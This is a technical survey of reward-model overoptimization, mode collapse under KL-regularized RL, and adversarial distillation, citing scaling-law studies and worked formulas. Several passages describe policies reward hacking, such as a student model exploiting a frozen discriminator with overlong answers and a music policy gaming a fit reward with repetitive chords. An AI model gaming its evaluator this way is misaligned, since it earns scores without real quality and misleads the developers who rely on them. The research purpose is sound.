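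Their explanation is that a discriminator's scores are accurate only in regions where it has trained. Replay keeps correcting the current discriminator with old samples, but a saved discriminator can't learn from the generator's new ones. The generator could therefore move into regions where the saved discriminators' scores were inaccurate and stayed that way.

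## What happens when a policy optimizes a fixed reward model

A policy that trains against a frozen reward model has the same problem as a generator that trains against saved discriminators, because the evaluator can't learn from the new outputs.

Optimizing a policy against a fixed reward model can cause two problems that people often conflate. The policy's outputs can get worse because the reward model scores some bad outputs too highly. They can also become less varied, even if every score is correct.

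### A rising score and falling quality

A reward model learns to score the answer a person chose above the one they rejected. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a reward model this way and trains a policy to earn higher scores from it.

Checking the scores against real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a large reward model in place of people. This 6-billion-parameter "gold" model compared 100,000 pairs of answers and always marked the one it scored higher as better. The researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on these labels, then optimized a policy against a proxy and tracked both scores. The proxy score corresponds to what a developer sees during training, and the gold score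 to true quality.

The experiments used reinforcement learning, which changes the policy's parameters, and best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ answers from the unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods, the gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the proxy score kept rising.

Gao and colleagues measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence from the optimized policy to the starting one, in units called nats because the logarithm is natural. For best-of-$n$ sampling, it is $\log n-(n-1)/n$. With $d$ as the square root of this divergence, two formulas fit the gain in gold score:

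$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d),\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d)=d(\alpha-\beta\log d)$$

The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how fast quality improves at first, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the proxy's errors reduce it. Both depend on the method and the reward model. For example, in best-of-$n$ sampling with $\alpha=1$ and $\beta=0.25$, the slope of the curve is $1-0.5d$, so the gold score peaks at $d=2$, where the KL divergence is 4 nats.

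| $d$ | KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from, $n$ | Gain in gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 6 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 147 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 9 | 22,000 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 million | 0 |

On this curve, choosing from 22,000 answers gives no better result than choosing from six. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula using data up to $n=1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n=60{,}000$. The formula for reinforcement learning peaks at $d=e^{\alpha/\beta-1}$. It probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

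Random errors in the proxy can't explain the fall in gold score. Suppose the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both follow bell curves with the same variance. Each extra point of proxy score then still raises the gold score by half a point on average. Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to the policy's drift away from the kinds of answer on which the reward model trained. If longer answers were always better in the training data, for instance, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after length has stopped helping. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that strong optimization pushes the policy toward outputs that were rare in the evaluator's training data, and that superficial features come to dominate the score.

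Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$. More comparisons also helped, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 did little better than chance. A policy five times as large gained less from optimization, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A penalty on the KL divergence only made the policy settle sooner, much as stopping early would, and didn't improve the gold score at any given distance from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their training settings.

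Removing the separate reward model doesn't solve the problem either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) reports a similar rise and fall in methods that train the policy directly on the comparisons.

The gold model scores each answer separately, so the curves measure only quality, and a policy that gave the same excellent answer every time could have a very high gold score.

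### How many comparisons a KL budget needs

Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for the effect of the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, proposed one in September 2026. If $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the largest KL divergence allowed, the attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\,K)}.$$

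The formula comes from a simplified model in which the true rewards of different answers are independent draws from a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each answer suits a given prompt with probability $p$. No policy can then gain more than

$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\big(K,\ \log(1+2pM)\big)}.$$

The limit from the data arises because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ answers, and even a policy that used the data perfectly could only pick the best of those that suit the prompt. The best of $m$ draws from a bell curve lies about $\sigma\sqrt{2\log m}$ above the average. If all the answers suit the prompt, raising $M$ from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit only from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations above the average.

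A developer should therefore increase $K$ in step with $\log M$, which means adding only about 2.3 nats for ten times as many comparisons. Adding less leaves possible gains unused, and adding more risks overoptimization.

Aouad and colleagues tested the formula with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on 600 to 300,000 comparisons and recorded its highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ explained 99.2 percent of the variation, $\log M$ 99.0 percent, $\sqrt M$ 80.3 percent and $M$ 57.1 percent. For the larger proxies, $\sqrt{\log M}$ did significantly better than $\log M$ when the labels had no noise. When the labels were noisy, with a third differing from the originals, $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy slightly better. The results are strong evidence for sharply diminishing returns but weaker evidence for the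 square root.

The formula also gives only the best attainable gain, which levels off once $K$ exceeds $\log M$, so unlike the earlier curves, it doesn't describe the fall after the peak. Aouad and colleagues used best-of-$n$ sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and have not yet tested the formula on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

### Losing variety to a correct reward

A policy can lose quality and variety together. The online essay *Mysteries of mode collapse* describes an OpenAI policy that was optimized too heavily against a reward model for summaries. It wrote its summaries in one peculiar template, with recurring misspellings such as "postponees". But a policy can also lose variety while all its answers stay good.

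The average reward of a policy $\pi$ is $\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)$, where $r(y)$ is the reward for answer $y$. This is linear in the probabilities, like the generator's loss against a fixed discriminator, so the policy maximizes it by always giving the answer with the highest reward. In *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) conclude that plain reward maximization unavoidably collapses a language model's distribution.

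Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting policy, $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi)=\sum_y\pi(y)\,r(y)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$$

Here $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty and has nothing to do with the coefficient in the overoptimization curves. To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y)=\frac{\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z},\qquad Z=\sum_y\pi_0(y)\,e^{r(y)/\beta},$$

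where $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Rearranging the definition gives $r(y)=\beta\log\big(Z\,\pi^*(y)/\pi_0(y)\big)$. Substituting this for the reward in $J$ cancels $\pi_0$ and leaves

$$J(\pi)=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*).$$

The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the second is zero only when $\pi=\pi^*$. The best policy is therefore $\pi^*$, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In Korbak and colleagues' Bayesian interpretation, $\pi_0$ is the prior and the reward is evidence.

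For any two answers, the normalizing constant cancels:

$$\frac{\pi^*(y_1)}{\pi^*(y_2)}=\frac{\pi_0(y_1)}{\pi_0(y_2)}\;e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/\beta}$$

Suppose a policy has two good answers, A and B. The table shows what percentage of its output $\pi^*$ gives to each answer in two cases.

| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Equally likely at the start, reward for A higher by 0.2 | 90 to 10 at the start, equal rewards |
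|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55 to 45 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.1 | 88 to 12 | 90 to 10 |
| 0.01 | almost 100 to 0.0000002 | 90 to 10 |

In the first case, a small difference in reward becomes a large difference in probability. The penalty does little to prevent this, because dropping B entirely raises the KL divergence by only $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. At $\beta=0.1$ the penalty is 0.07, less than the 0.1 that the policy gains in average reward, so even a total collapse onto A scores higher than the original even split.

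In the second case, the starting imbalance never evens out, however strong or weak the penalty. Equal rewards are common in mathematics and programming, where an automatic check often gives 1 to any correct answer and 0 to any wrong one. Training then doesn't change how likely a correct but unusual solution is relative to the usual one.

### Nonzero probability is not variety

Two papers draw seemingly opposite conclusions from this optimum. Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, include a proof headed with the claim that KL and entropy regularization "prevent mode collapse." GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that common settings make the optimum concentrate on one kind of answer.

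The two papers use the same mathematics but disagree about what counts as collapse. Juneja and colleagues prove that the optimum has full support, which means it gives some probability to every answer the starting policy could produce, because an exponential is never zero. GX-Chen and colleagues call a policy multimodal only if all high-reward answers have high probability, which is a much stronger requirement.

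At $\beta=0.01$, the optimum in the first case of the table gives B a probability of about two in a billion. The optimum has full support, but that means only that no answer's probability has fallen to zero. A user would need to draw nearly 500 million answers to expect to see B once. With the starting policy as the reference distribution, this is $(0.000000002,\,0.5)$ mode collapse under Lin and colleagues' definition, which is nearly the most severe collapse possible for half the distribution.

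GX-Chen and colleagues give a more extreme example using typical training settings. With $\beta=0.001$ and a reward gap of 0.1 between two answers that start out equally likely, the higher-reward answer becomes more than $10^{43}$ times as probable as the other.

Reversing the KL divergence in the penalty to $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_0\|\pi)$ doesn't reliably preserve variety. Many researchers expected it to, because minimizing a divergence in that order is mode-covering, but the policy optimizes the reward as well as the penalty. GX-Chen and colleagues show that either order can lead to one mode or several, depending on the rewards, the starting probabilities and $\beta$. When the rewards are equal, both orders preserve the imbalance in the starting probabilities.

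They also trained a language model with 3 billion parameters to answer either 1 or 2, and rewarded both answers equally. Across different penalty strengths and random seeds, the model ended up giving only one answer in all but one of the ordinary runs, usually 1, which it had favored from the start.

This outcome is worse than the formula for $\pi^*$ implies. When two answers have equal rewards, the optimal policy keeps their starting ratio, so the ratio of 2s to 1s should not have changed. Unless the model almost never answered 2 to begin with, something in training must have enlarged the imbalance.

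### How a small lead grows

Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer an explanation. They consider a policy that chooses among a list of outcomes, with an adjustable number for each that determines its probability $p_i$ through the usual softmax function. The advantage $a_i$ is the reward for outcome $i$ minus the policy's current average reward. If training raises the average reward by infinitely small gradient steps, then

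$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{p_i}{p_j}=p_i a_i-p_j a_j.$$

The policy update multiplies each outcome's advantage by its probability, because the policy learns more from outcomes it produces more often. If two outcomes have the same positive advantage, the more common one gains more probability, and the gap between them widens.

For example, suppose a policy gives correct answer A 40 percent of the time, correct answer B 20 percent and a wrong answer 40 percent. The reward is 1 for A and B and 0 for the wrong answer, so the average reward is 0.6 and each correct answer has an advantage of 0.4. The right-hand side is then $0.16-0.08$, which is positive, so A becomes more likely relative to B. By the time the wrong answer has fallen to 1 percent, A is at 88 percent and B at 11 percent. Although A and B always earn the same reward, the ratio between them has grown from 2:1 to about 8:1.

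Sinha and colleagues call collapse inevitable under this objective, even with equal rewards, but the drift depends on the presence of a worse outcome. If the policy produced only A and B, both advantages would be zero and the ratio would not change, so the drift slows as wrong answers become rare. A KL penalty also changes the objective, and the optimum of the penalized objective, $\pi^*$, would restore the 2 to 1 ratio in the example. With a weak penalty, though, the policy may first move far from that ratio and return slowly.

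An outcome can start out more likely than another simply because there are more ways to reach it. Sinha and colleagues built a grid with two goals that earned the same reward, one reachable by 35 paths and the other by 7. The policy found both early in training, then almost completely abandoned the one with fewer paths. Such differences are common in language, where some ideas can be worded naturally in far more ways than others.

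### Familiar text and other causes

The reward itself may also favor common answers. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) found that the people who compare answers systematically prefer familiar text. The researchers argue that this tendency, which they call typicality bias, plays a central role in language models' loss of variety.

The formula for $\pi^*$ shows how strong the effect can be. Suppose the reward includes a bonus of $c\log\pi_0(y)$, which is larger for answers that are more likely under the starting policy. Among answers of equal quality, $\pi^*$ is then proportional to $\pi_0(y)^{1+c/\beta}$. With $c=\beta=0.1$, the starting probabilities are squared, and a 90 to 10 split between two answers becomes about 99 to 1.

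*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) points out that a reward model can predict people's preferences perfectly and still contain typicality bias, so collecting more comparisons of the same kind won't remove it. Using language models as judges may not remove it either, since *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) cites evidence that the models' apparent preference for their own writing is really a preference for text that is easy for them to predict.

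Comparisons between training stages also suggest that preference training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work by Liu in which fine-tuning on example answers preserved variety, but direct preference optimization reduced it. Direct preference optimization trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. After this training, 40 to 79 percent of the questions in a truthfulness test got answers that all had essentially the same meaning. However, *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that fine-tuning on examples can leave a model with too little variety or too much, depending on the model and the data.

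*Mysteries of mode collapse*, a well-known early report, compared OpenAI's text-davinci-002 with davinci, a model trained only to predict text. Asked for a random integer between 0 and 100, davinci spread its answers fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favored 97. Asked whether bugs are real, text-davinci-002 repeatedly replied, in nearly the same words, that there is no one answer. The original title attributed the behavior to RLHF. A later correction, based on several sources, said OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, and the title no longer includes the term. OpenAI had described the model's training method only as similar but slightly different.

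The observations are still valid, but they can't show that reinforcement learning caused the repetition. They fit broader evidence that other kinds of training on human feedback can also reduce variety.

### Changing the reward or the prompt

If the optimum itself lacks variety, a better training algorithm will only reach it more reliably. GX-Chen and colleagues therefore change the reward. Their method, mode anchored reward augmentation or MARA, picks a good answer $z$ that is likely under the starting policy. It then replaces the reward of every answer $y$ above a chosen quality threshold with

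$$r(z)+\beta\big(\log\pi_0(z)-\log\pi_0(y)\big).$$

Putting this into the formula for $\pi^*$ cancels $\pi_0(y)$, so every answer above the threshold becomes equally likely. With the 90 to 10 split and equal rewards of 1, the rarer answer would get a reward of about 1.22 at $\beta=0.1$, just enough to offset its lower initial probability.

In the test with 1 and 2, many runs with MARA learned to give both answers about equally often. The results for open-ended chat were mixed. With MARA, the average number of distinct kinds of answer was 4.1 or 4.6, depending on the direction of the KL divergence, compared with 4.0 for the starting model and 3.9 to 4.0 for two standard algorithms. But a measure of how much the answers differed in meaning fell from 0.22 to about 0.19 with MARA, as it did with the standard algorithms.

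MARA also makes the policy more dependent on the reward model. The starting policy rarely produces gibberish, and the KL penalty normally helps keep it rare. But if the reward model mistakenly scores some gibberish above the threshold, MARA's target makes that gibberish as likely as any good answer.

Sinha and colleagues propose inverse probability scaling, which divides each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy produces it. This cancels the multiplication that lets a small lead grow. The policy then comes to rest when each outcome's probability is proportional to its reward:

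$$p_i=\frac{r_i}{\sum_k r_k}$$

When a policy samples answers in proportion to their reward, rewards of 1 and 0.8 lead to a split of 56 to 44, compared with 88 to 12 for the KL-regularized optimum at $\beta=0.1$. The drawback is that many poor answers can add up. If one answer earns 1 and a hundred others earn 0.01 each, the poor answers make up half of the output.

The method samples a group of answers to the same prompt and estimates each outcome's probability from how often it appears in the group. An answer's reward therefore falls when others in the group repeat it, even though the evaluator still scores each answer separately. Minibatch discrimination similarly made a GAN's discriminator sensitive to repetition.

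Sinha and colleagues added inverse probability scaling to GRPO, a common algorithm that compares each answer's reward with the average for its group. They tested it on three kinds of problem with many valid solutions and measured what percentage of those solutions the trained policy found.

| Problem | GRPO | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs that fit experimental data | 16.0 | 43.9 |
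| 3D structures that fit a view from above | 31.6 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules that fit genetic observations | 9.5 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but the method was sensitive to its settings. On the causal problems, with one setting of the limit that stops rare outcomes from getting enormous rewards, the figure was 43.9 percent for groups of 16 answers, 25.6 percent for groups of 32 and 42.2 percent for groups of 64. It is also easy to tell when two solutions to the problems are the same. For an essay or a story, a developer would first have to define which differences count.

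Other remedies leave the trained policy unchanged. The simplest is to raise the temperature, a setting that makes unlikely words more common, but this did not restore variety to text-davinci-002's answers. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into nonsense before the standard reply stopped dominating. Changes to the prompt have worked better. Zhang and colleagues ask the model to list possible answers with their probabilities instead of giving a single answer. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* has the model write a random string first and then derive its answer from it. With some reasoning models, this came close to random sampling, so those models could still produce at least some of the missing variety.

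## Evaluators retrained alongside the model they judge

A GAN's discriminator keeps training on the generator's latest samples, so it can correct a score that the generator has learned to exploit, unlike a frozen reward model scoring a policy. In 2022, participants in an online forum discussion disagreed about whether this difference makes mode collapse and overoptimization separate problems.

### A dispute about GANs and reward models

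In a discussion of AI systems that check each other's work, one participant warned that when a model and its supervisor train together, as in a GAN, both can drift toward outputs that people would not consider good. The participant treated overoptimization as an example of the same danger, arguing that even if a learned metric closely matches true quality on most outputs, the output with the highest score may still be bad. Maximizing the metric pushes toward extreme outputs, where the metric is most likely to be wrong.

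Suppose a reward model scores all but one of a million possible answers almost exactly right, but enormously overrates the remaining one, which is worthless. Its average error is tiny, but a policy that maximizes the score will give that worthless answer.

A researcher who worked on the scaling laws for overoptimization objected to the comparison with GANs because the reward model in those experiments had learned only from the original policy's answers, whereas a discriminator constantly receives new data. The researcher expected repeated retraining to reduce overoptimization, and considered overoptimization "largely unrelated" to GAN mode collapse.

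Another participant doubted that mode collapse was still a problem, arguing that most of the evidence came from small, outdated networks and that nobody had shown that scaling up BigGAN failed to solve it. This participant also found Brock and colleagues' small-batch explanation plausible. But few people have trained very large GANs, so the lack of reported failures is weak evidence, and Brock and colleagues offered their explanation only as a conjecture.

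The participant who made the comparison had also called the risk of a bad joint outcome "well understood". A fourth participant disputed that this was true even of ordinary GANs, and said that collapse among AI systems that check each other would follow different dynamics. The first participant then clarified that researchers knew the problem existed but not how to solve it.

The argument about extreme outputs explains why a policy finds answers with wrong scores, but not why a generator repeats one perfect photograph, which deserves its high score. The reply about new data applies to both cases, but retraining might fix only one of them.

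### What retraining should change

Gao and colleagues expected repeated rounds of RLHF, in which developers collect new comparisons and retrain the reward model as the policy changes, to reduce "extremal Goodhart" but not "regressional Goodhart". Both terms refer to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target.

Regressional Goodhart comes from random error. An answer with a very high score is probably good, but random error probably also raised its score above its true quality. Extremal Goodhart occurs when the policy's answers differ so much from those in the reward model's training data that the usual relation between score and quality no longer holds. New comparisons help with extremal Goodhart by bringing the training data closer to the policy's current answers, but any finite set of noisy comparisons still leaves some regressional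 Goodhart.

The researcher in the forum discussion expected retraining to lower $\beta$, the coefficient for the proxy's errors in the formulas for the gain in gold score. For best-of-$n$ sampling, the gain is $d(\alpha-\beta d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence. It reaches its maximum of $\alpha^2/(4\beta)$ at $d=\alpha/(2\beta)$. With $\alpha=1$, halving $\beta$ from 0.25 to 0.125 would double the maximum gain from 1 to 2 and move the peak from a KL divergence of 4 nats to 16. The gain would still fall after that peak, so retraining with this effect would delay overoptimization but not prevent it.

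### A frozen discriminator and a co-trained one

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (Ye, Dong and colleagues, 2025) compares a frozen evaluator with a co-trained one. Distillation trains a smaller model, the student, to imitate a larger one, the teacher. The teacher was OpenAI's GPT-5-Chat, and the students were open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers could see the teacher's answers but not the probabilities it assigned to them.

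Their method, generative adversarial distillation or GAD, treats the student as a generator:

1. The student first trains for one pass through the data on the teacher's answers, while the discriminator learns to tell the two models' answers apart.
2. For each prompt $x$, the student then writes eight answers. The discriminator, a language model of the same size as the student, gives each answer $y$ a score $D(y)$.
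3. The reinforcement learning algorithm GRPO trains the student to raise the average score of its answers.
4. The discriminator trains on pairs of answers to the same prompt, one from the teacher, $y_T$, and one from the student, $y_S$. It lowers the loss $-\log\sigma\big(D(y_T)-D(y_S)\big)$, where $\sigma$ turns the difference in scores into a probability.

Jolicoeur-Martineau introduced this kind of paired loss for GANs, and reward models use it to learn human preferences. The discriminator still scores each answer separately.

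For the frozen version, Ye and colleagues trained a discriminator for two passes on the answers of a student that had finished the first step, then used it as a fixed reward model. After about 300 training steps, the student began to exploit this reward model with answers of up to 1,300 tokens (word fragments). The teacher's answers to the main test prompts averaged 329 tokens. With the co-trained discriminator, training remained stable to the end.

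The frozen discriminator had been trained on answers of ordinary length, so it had not learned to reject very long ones. The co-trained discriminator could learn to reject them as soon as the student began to write them. The comparison supports the reply in the forum discussion, at least for this kind of error.

However, answers still grew longer, though less extremely. The table shows scores and average lengths on the main test set. GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, rated each answer against a reference answer it had written, and a score of 50 means the two were equally good. "Imitation" means ordinary training on the teacher's answers.

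| Student | Score before | Imitation | GAD | Tokens before | Imitation | GAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 45.8 | 47.5 | 48.9 | 339 | 318 | 438 |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 48.7 | 49.2 | 50.8 | 345 | 320 | 414 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 50.0 | 50.6 | 52.1 | 322 | 319 | 439 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 44.0 | 47.6 | 48.1 | 334 | 329 | 372 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 46.9 | 49.7 | 50.3 | 329 | 320 | 395 |

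The GAD students' answers were 13 to 33 percent longer than the teacher's, while the imitation students' answers were about the same length as the teacher's. Ye and colleagues chose which version of each student to report partly by whether its answers were an acceptable length. That rule would have hidden some failures, but it can't explain the contrast with the frozen discriminator.

Length may also have raised the scores, because GPT-4o was told to consider level of detail. The largest student scored slightly above its teacher, at 52.1 against 51.7, and its answers were a third longer. But human judges preferred GAD to the alternatives in most comparisons, so length probably doesn't fully explain the scores.

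Co-training also depended on balance between the two networks. Skipping the discriminator's preparation in the first step lowered the 7-billion-parameter student's score from 50.8 to 49.0, below that of ordinary imitation. The smallest student scored 47.8 with a 7-billion-parameter discriminator and 48.9 with a 3-billion-parameter one. A larger discriminator led to more distinct faces in Arora and Zhang's GAN experiments, but Ye and colleagues measured only the quality of answers, not whether a student gave varied answers to the same prompt.

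### The score as a ratio

In *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation*, Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) worked out what the discriminator in GAD would learn under ideal conditions. For a given prompt, $\tau(y)$ is the probability that the teacher gives answer $y$, and $q(y)$ is the probability of $y$ among the *negatives*, the student answers that the discriminator learns to score lower.

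Take any two answers, $i$ and $j$, and write $d$ for the score of $i$ minus the score of $j$. The two answers meet in training in either of two ways. With probability $\tau_i q_j$, the teacher gives $i$ and the student gives $j$. With probability $\tau_j q_i$, it is the other way around. Together these cases add

$$\tau_i q_j\log(1+e^{-d})+\tau_j q_i\log(1+e^{d})$$

to the discriminator's loss. The slope of this expression is zero when $e^d=\tau_i q_j/(\tau_j q_i)$, so the best difference in scores is

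$$d=\log\frac{\tau_i}{q_i}-\log\frac{\tau_j}{q_j}.$$

A single score function satisfies this condition for every pair at once:

$$r^*(y)=\log\frac{\tau(y)}{q(y)}+c.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for all answers to the prompt, so it doesn't affect comparisons between them. The proof assumes a finite list of answers, each with nonzero probability under both distributions, and a discriminator that can give any answer any score.

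Because $q(y)$ is in the denominator, an answer's score falls as the student gives it more often. If the student doubles an answer's frequency, the updated score drops by $\log 2$, or 0.69. A fixed reward stays the same however often the policy gives the same answer.

Suppose the teacher gives answers A and B equally often, but the student gives A 90 percent of the time. If the negatives come from the current student, the ideal scores are −0.59 for A and 1.61 for B, so training pushes the student toward B. A frozen reward model that scored A and B equally would not push the student toward either answer.

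The formula also shows what the student is minimizing. If its distribution is $\pi$ and the negatives come from that same distribution, its average score, apart from $c$, is

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\log\frac{\tau(y)}{\pi(y)}=-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\tau).$$

Each small update to the student holds the scores fixed, even though $\pi$ also appears in their denominator. This doesn't change the slope, because the missing term is the total change in the student's probabilities, which is zero since they always add up to 1. With an ideal, up-to-date discriminator, a small step that raises the average score therefore reduces $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\|\tau)$, the student's divergence from the teacher.

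This order of the divergence is mode-seeking, which explains the result of a toy experiment by Ye and colleagues. The teacher produced the numbers 0 to 9 from a mixture of bell curves, and the student could represent only one bell curve. Ordinary imitation spread the student's output over all the numbers, while GAD concentrated it on the modes the student could reach. Ye and colleagues credit this behavior with making distillation more effective, but a student too limited to match its teacher loses some of the teacher's variety.

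A student that could match the teacher would have no such conflict, since the divergence is zero only when the two distributions are the same. But the ratio preserves variety only if the evaluator is retrained as the student changes. If the scores stay fixed, the student does best by giving only the answer with the highest ratio, which is the one it most underproduces. A large enough step toward that answer would make the student overproduce it, as in the cycle between two outputs.

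Real discriminators also have much less information than the theorem assumes. The training data contain one teacher answer per prompt, so they can't show that the teacher would have answered differently a fifth of the time. The discriminator has to infer such proportions from other prompts. It can probably learn general features, such as typical length or tone, much more easily than the range of good answers to one question.

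### Keeping old negatives

The ratio changes whenever the student changes, so the reward does too. In an example from Ma and colleagues, the student can respond to a prompt with a correct answer, a false answer or an unhelpful refusal. If the student switches from false answers to refusals, the discriminator stops receiving false answers, even though the student could easily return to them.

One remedy resembles the replay of old samples in GANs. A pool stores 4,096 recent comparisons, each with a prompt, the teacher's answer and a student's answer. Half of every discriminator batch comes from the pool and half from the current student. The old comparisons take the place of new ones in the batch, so the discriminator needs no extra training. The student learns only from its own current answers.

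If $h$ is the distribution of answers in the pool and $\rho$ is its share of the batch, the negatives follow the mixture

$$q=(1-\rho)\pi+\rho h.$$

Ma and colleagues illustrate the effect with two answers. The teacher gives A 80 percent of the time, but after a sudden shift the student gives it only 20 percent of the time. Without a pool, the ideal score for A exceeds the one for B by

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.2}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.8}=\log 16\approx2.77.$$

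Now suppose the pool contains equal numbers of A and B and supplies half of the negatives. The negatives are then 35 percent A and 65 percent B, and the gap is

$$\log\frac{0.8}{0.35}-\log\frac{0.2}{0.65}\approx2.01.$$

A still scores higher, so the student moves in the right direction, but one unusual batch of answers affects the reward less.

In this example, the smaller gap would not change the student's training. GRPO subtracts the average score of the eight answers and divides by their standard deviation, which cancels out the size of the gap when there are only two different scores. The pool matters when there are more than two kinds of answer, because it can then change the relative distances between their scores or their order.

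The pool also introduces a bias, as replay does in GANs. Suppose the student recovers and gives A exactly 80 percent of the time, while the pool still contains equal numbers of each answer. The negatives are now 65 percent A, and A scores 0.77 higher than B, even though the student already matches the teacher. If the student gave only A, A would still score 0.29 higher than B. The earlier excess of B in the pool would therefore push the student toward never giving B.

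This pressure should be brief, since the pool covers only about 16 training steps. Ma and colleagues prove that the pool makes the reward more accurate on average if it removes more random error than it adds in bias. They assume this condition holds in practice but do not measure it.

They tested the method with two students of similar size and the same GPT-5-Chat answers, and used three other language models as judges. The table gives average scores over four sets of test prompts. As before, a score of 50 means equal to the reference answer. The judges differ in strictness, so only scores within a row are comparable.

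| Student and judge | Before training | GAD | GAD with a pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen2.5 72B | 48.1 | 48.7 | 49.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Qwen3.5 27B | 41.5 | 42.6 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, judged by Gemma 3 27B | 42.4 | 45.1 | 47.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Qwen2.5 72B | 46.0 | 48.1 | 49.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Qwen3.5 27B | 37.5 | 41.6 | 42.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, judged by Gemma 3 27B | 39.8 | 43.1 | 45.1 |

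The pool raised the average score by 1.0 to 2.0 points. It helped in all 24 combinations of student, judge and test set, but these share prompts and answers, so they are not independent tests. Ma and colleagues repeated the training three times for each student.

They also recorded how often the discriminator scored the teacher's answer above a new answer from the current student. If this accuracy falls below 50 percent, the student has found answers that the discriminator usually scores above the teacher's. Such a dip is a direct sign of a momentary weakness, because the next update can correct it. In one run of 748 updates, accuracy dipped below 50 percent six times with ordinary GAD and once with the pool. The lowest accuracy was 41.4 percent with ordinary GAD and 46.1 percent with the pool, and accuracy varied less over time with the pool.

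These figures come from a single run, and they reflect changes in the student as well as in the discriminator. Six dips in 748 updates is also a low rate. With ordinary GAD, the discriminator told the student from its teacher with an average accuracy of 89.4 percent, so the student was far from matching the teacher.

None of the tests measured variety. The students picked the most likely token at each step, which produces one fixed answer per prompt. A student that could no longer produce any other answer could have scored just as well.

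### Combining a discriminator with another reward

A discriminator rewards resemblance, so developers who want correct or useful outputs may combine it with a second reward. Let $v(y)$ be that second reward, let $h(y)$ now be the distribution of real examples, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on an ideal, up-to-date discriminator. The policy's average total reward is then, apart from a constant,

$$\sum_y\pi(y)\,v(y)-\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,h).$$

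This has the same form as reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, except that the penalty pulls the policy toward real examples instead of toward its starting point. The best policy is therefore proportional to $h(y)\,e^{v(y)/\lambda}$.

Suppose people solve a problem by method A 60 percent of the time and by method B 30 percent, and get it wrong the other 10 percent. An automatic check gives 1 to a correct solution and 0 to a wrong one. With $\lambda=0.5$, the best policy uses A about 66 percent of the time and B about 33 percent, and fails about 1.5 percent. The check reduces errors, while the discriminator keeps A and B in the same two-to-one ratio as in people's solutions.

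The check rejects solutions that only look right, but it rewards the thousandth copy of a solution as much as the first. The discriminator can accept solutions that only look right, but if it keeps learning, it lowers the score of an overused solution. How well this works depends on whether the discriminator can tell A from B.

*Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025) applies this combination to a task that requires variety. A policy plays chords to accompany a melody without knowing which notes come next. When it trains only on a reward for chords that fit the melody, it tends to exploit that reward by playing simple, repetitive accompaniment. The method adds to this reward the score of a discriminator that keeps learning to distinguish the policy's playing from real music.

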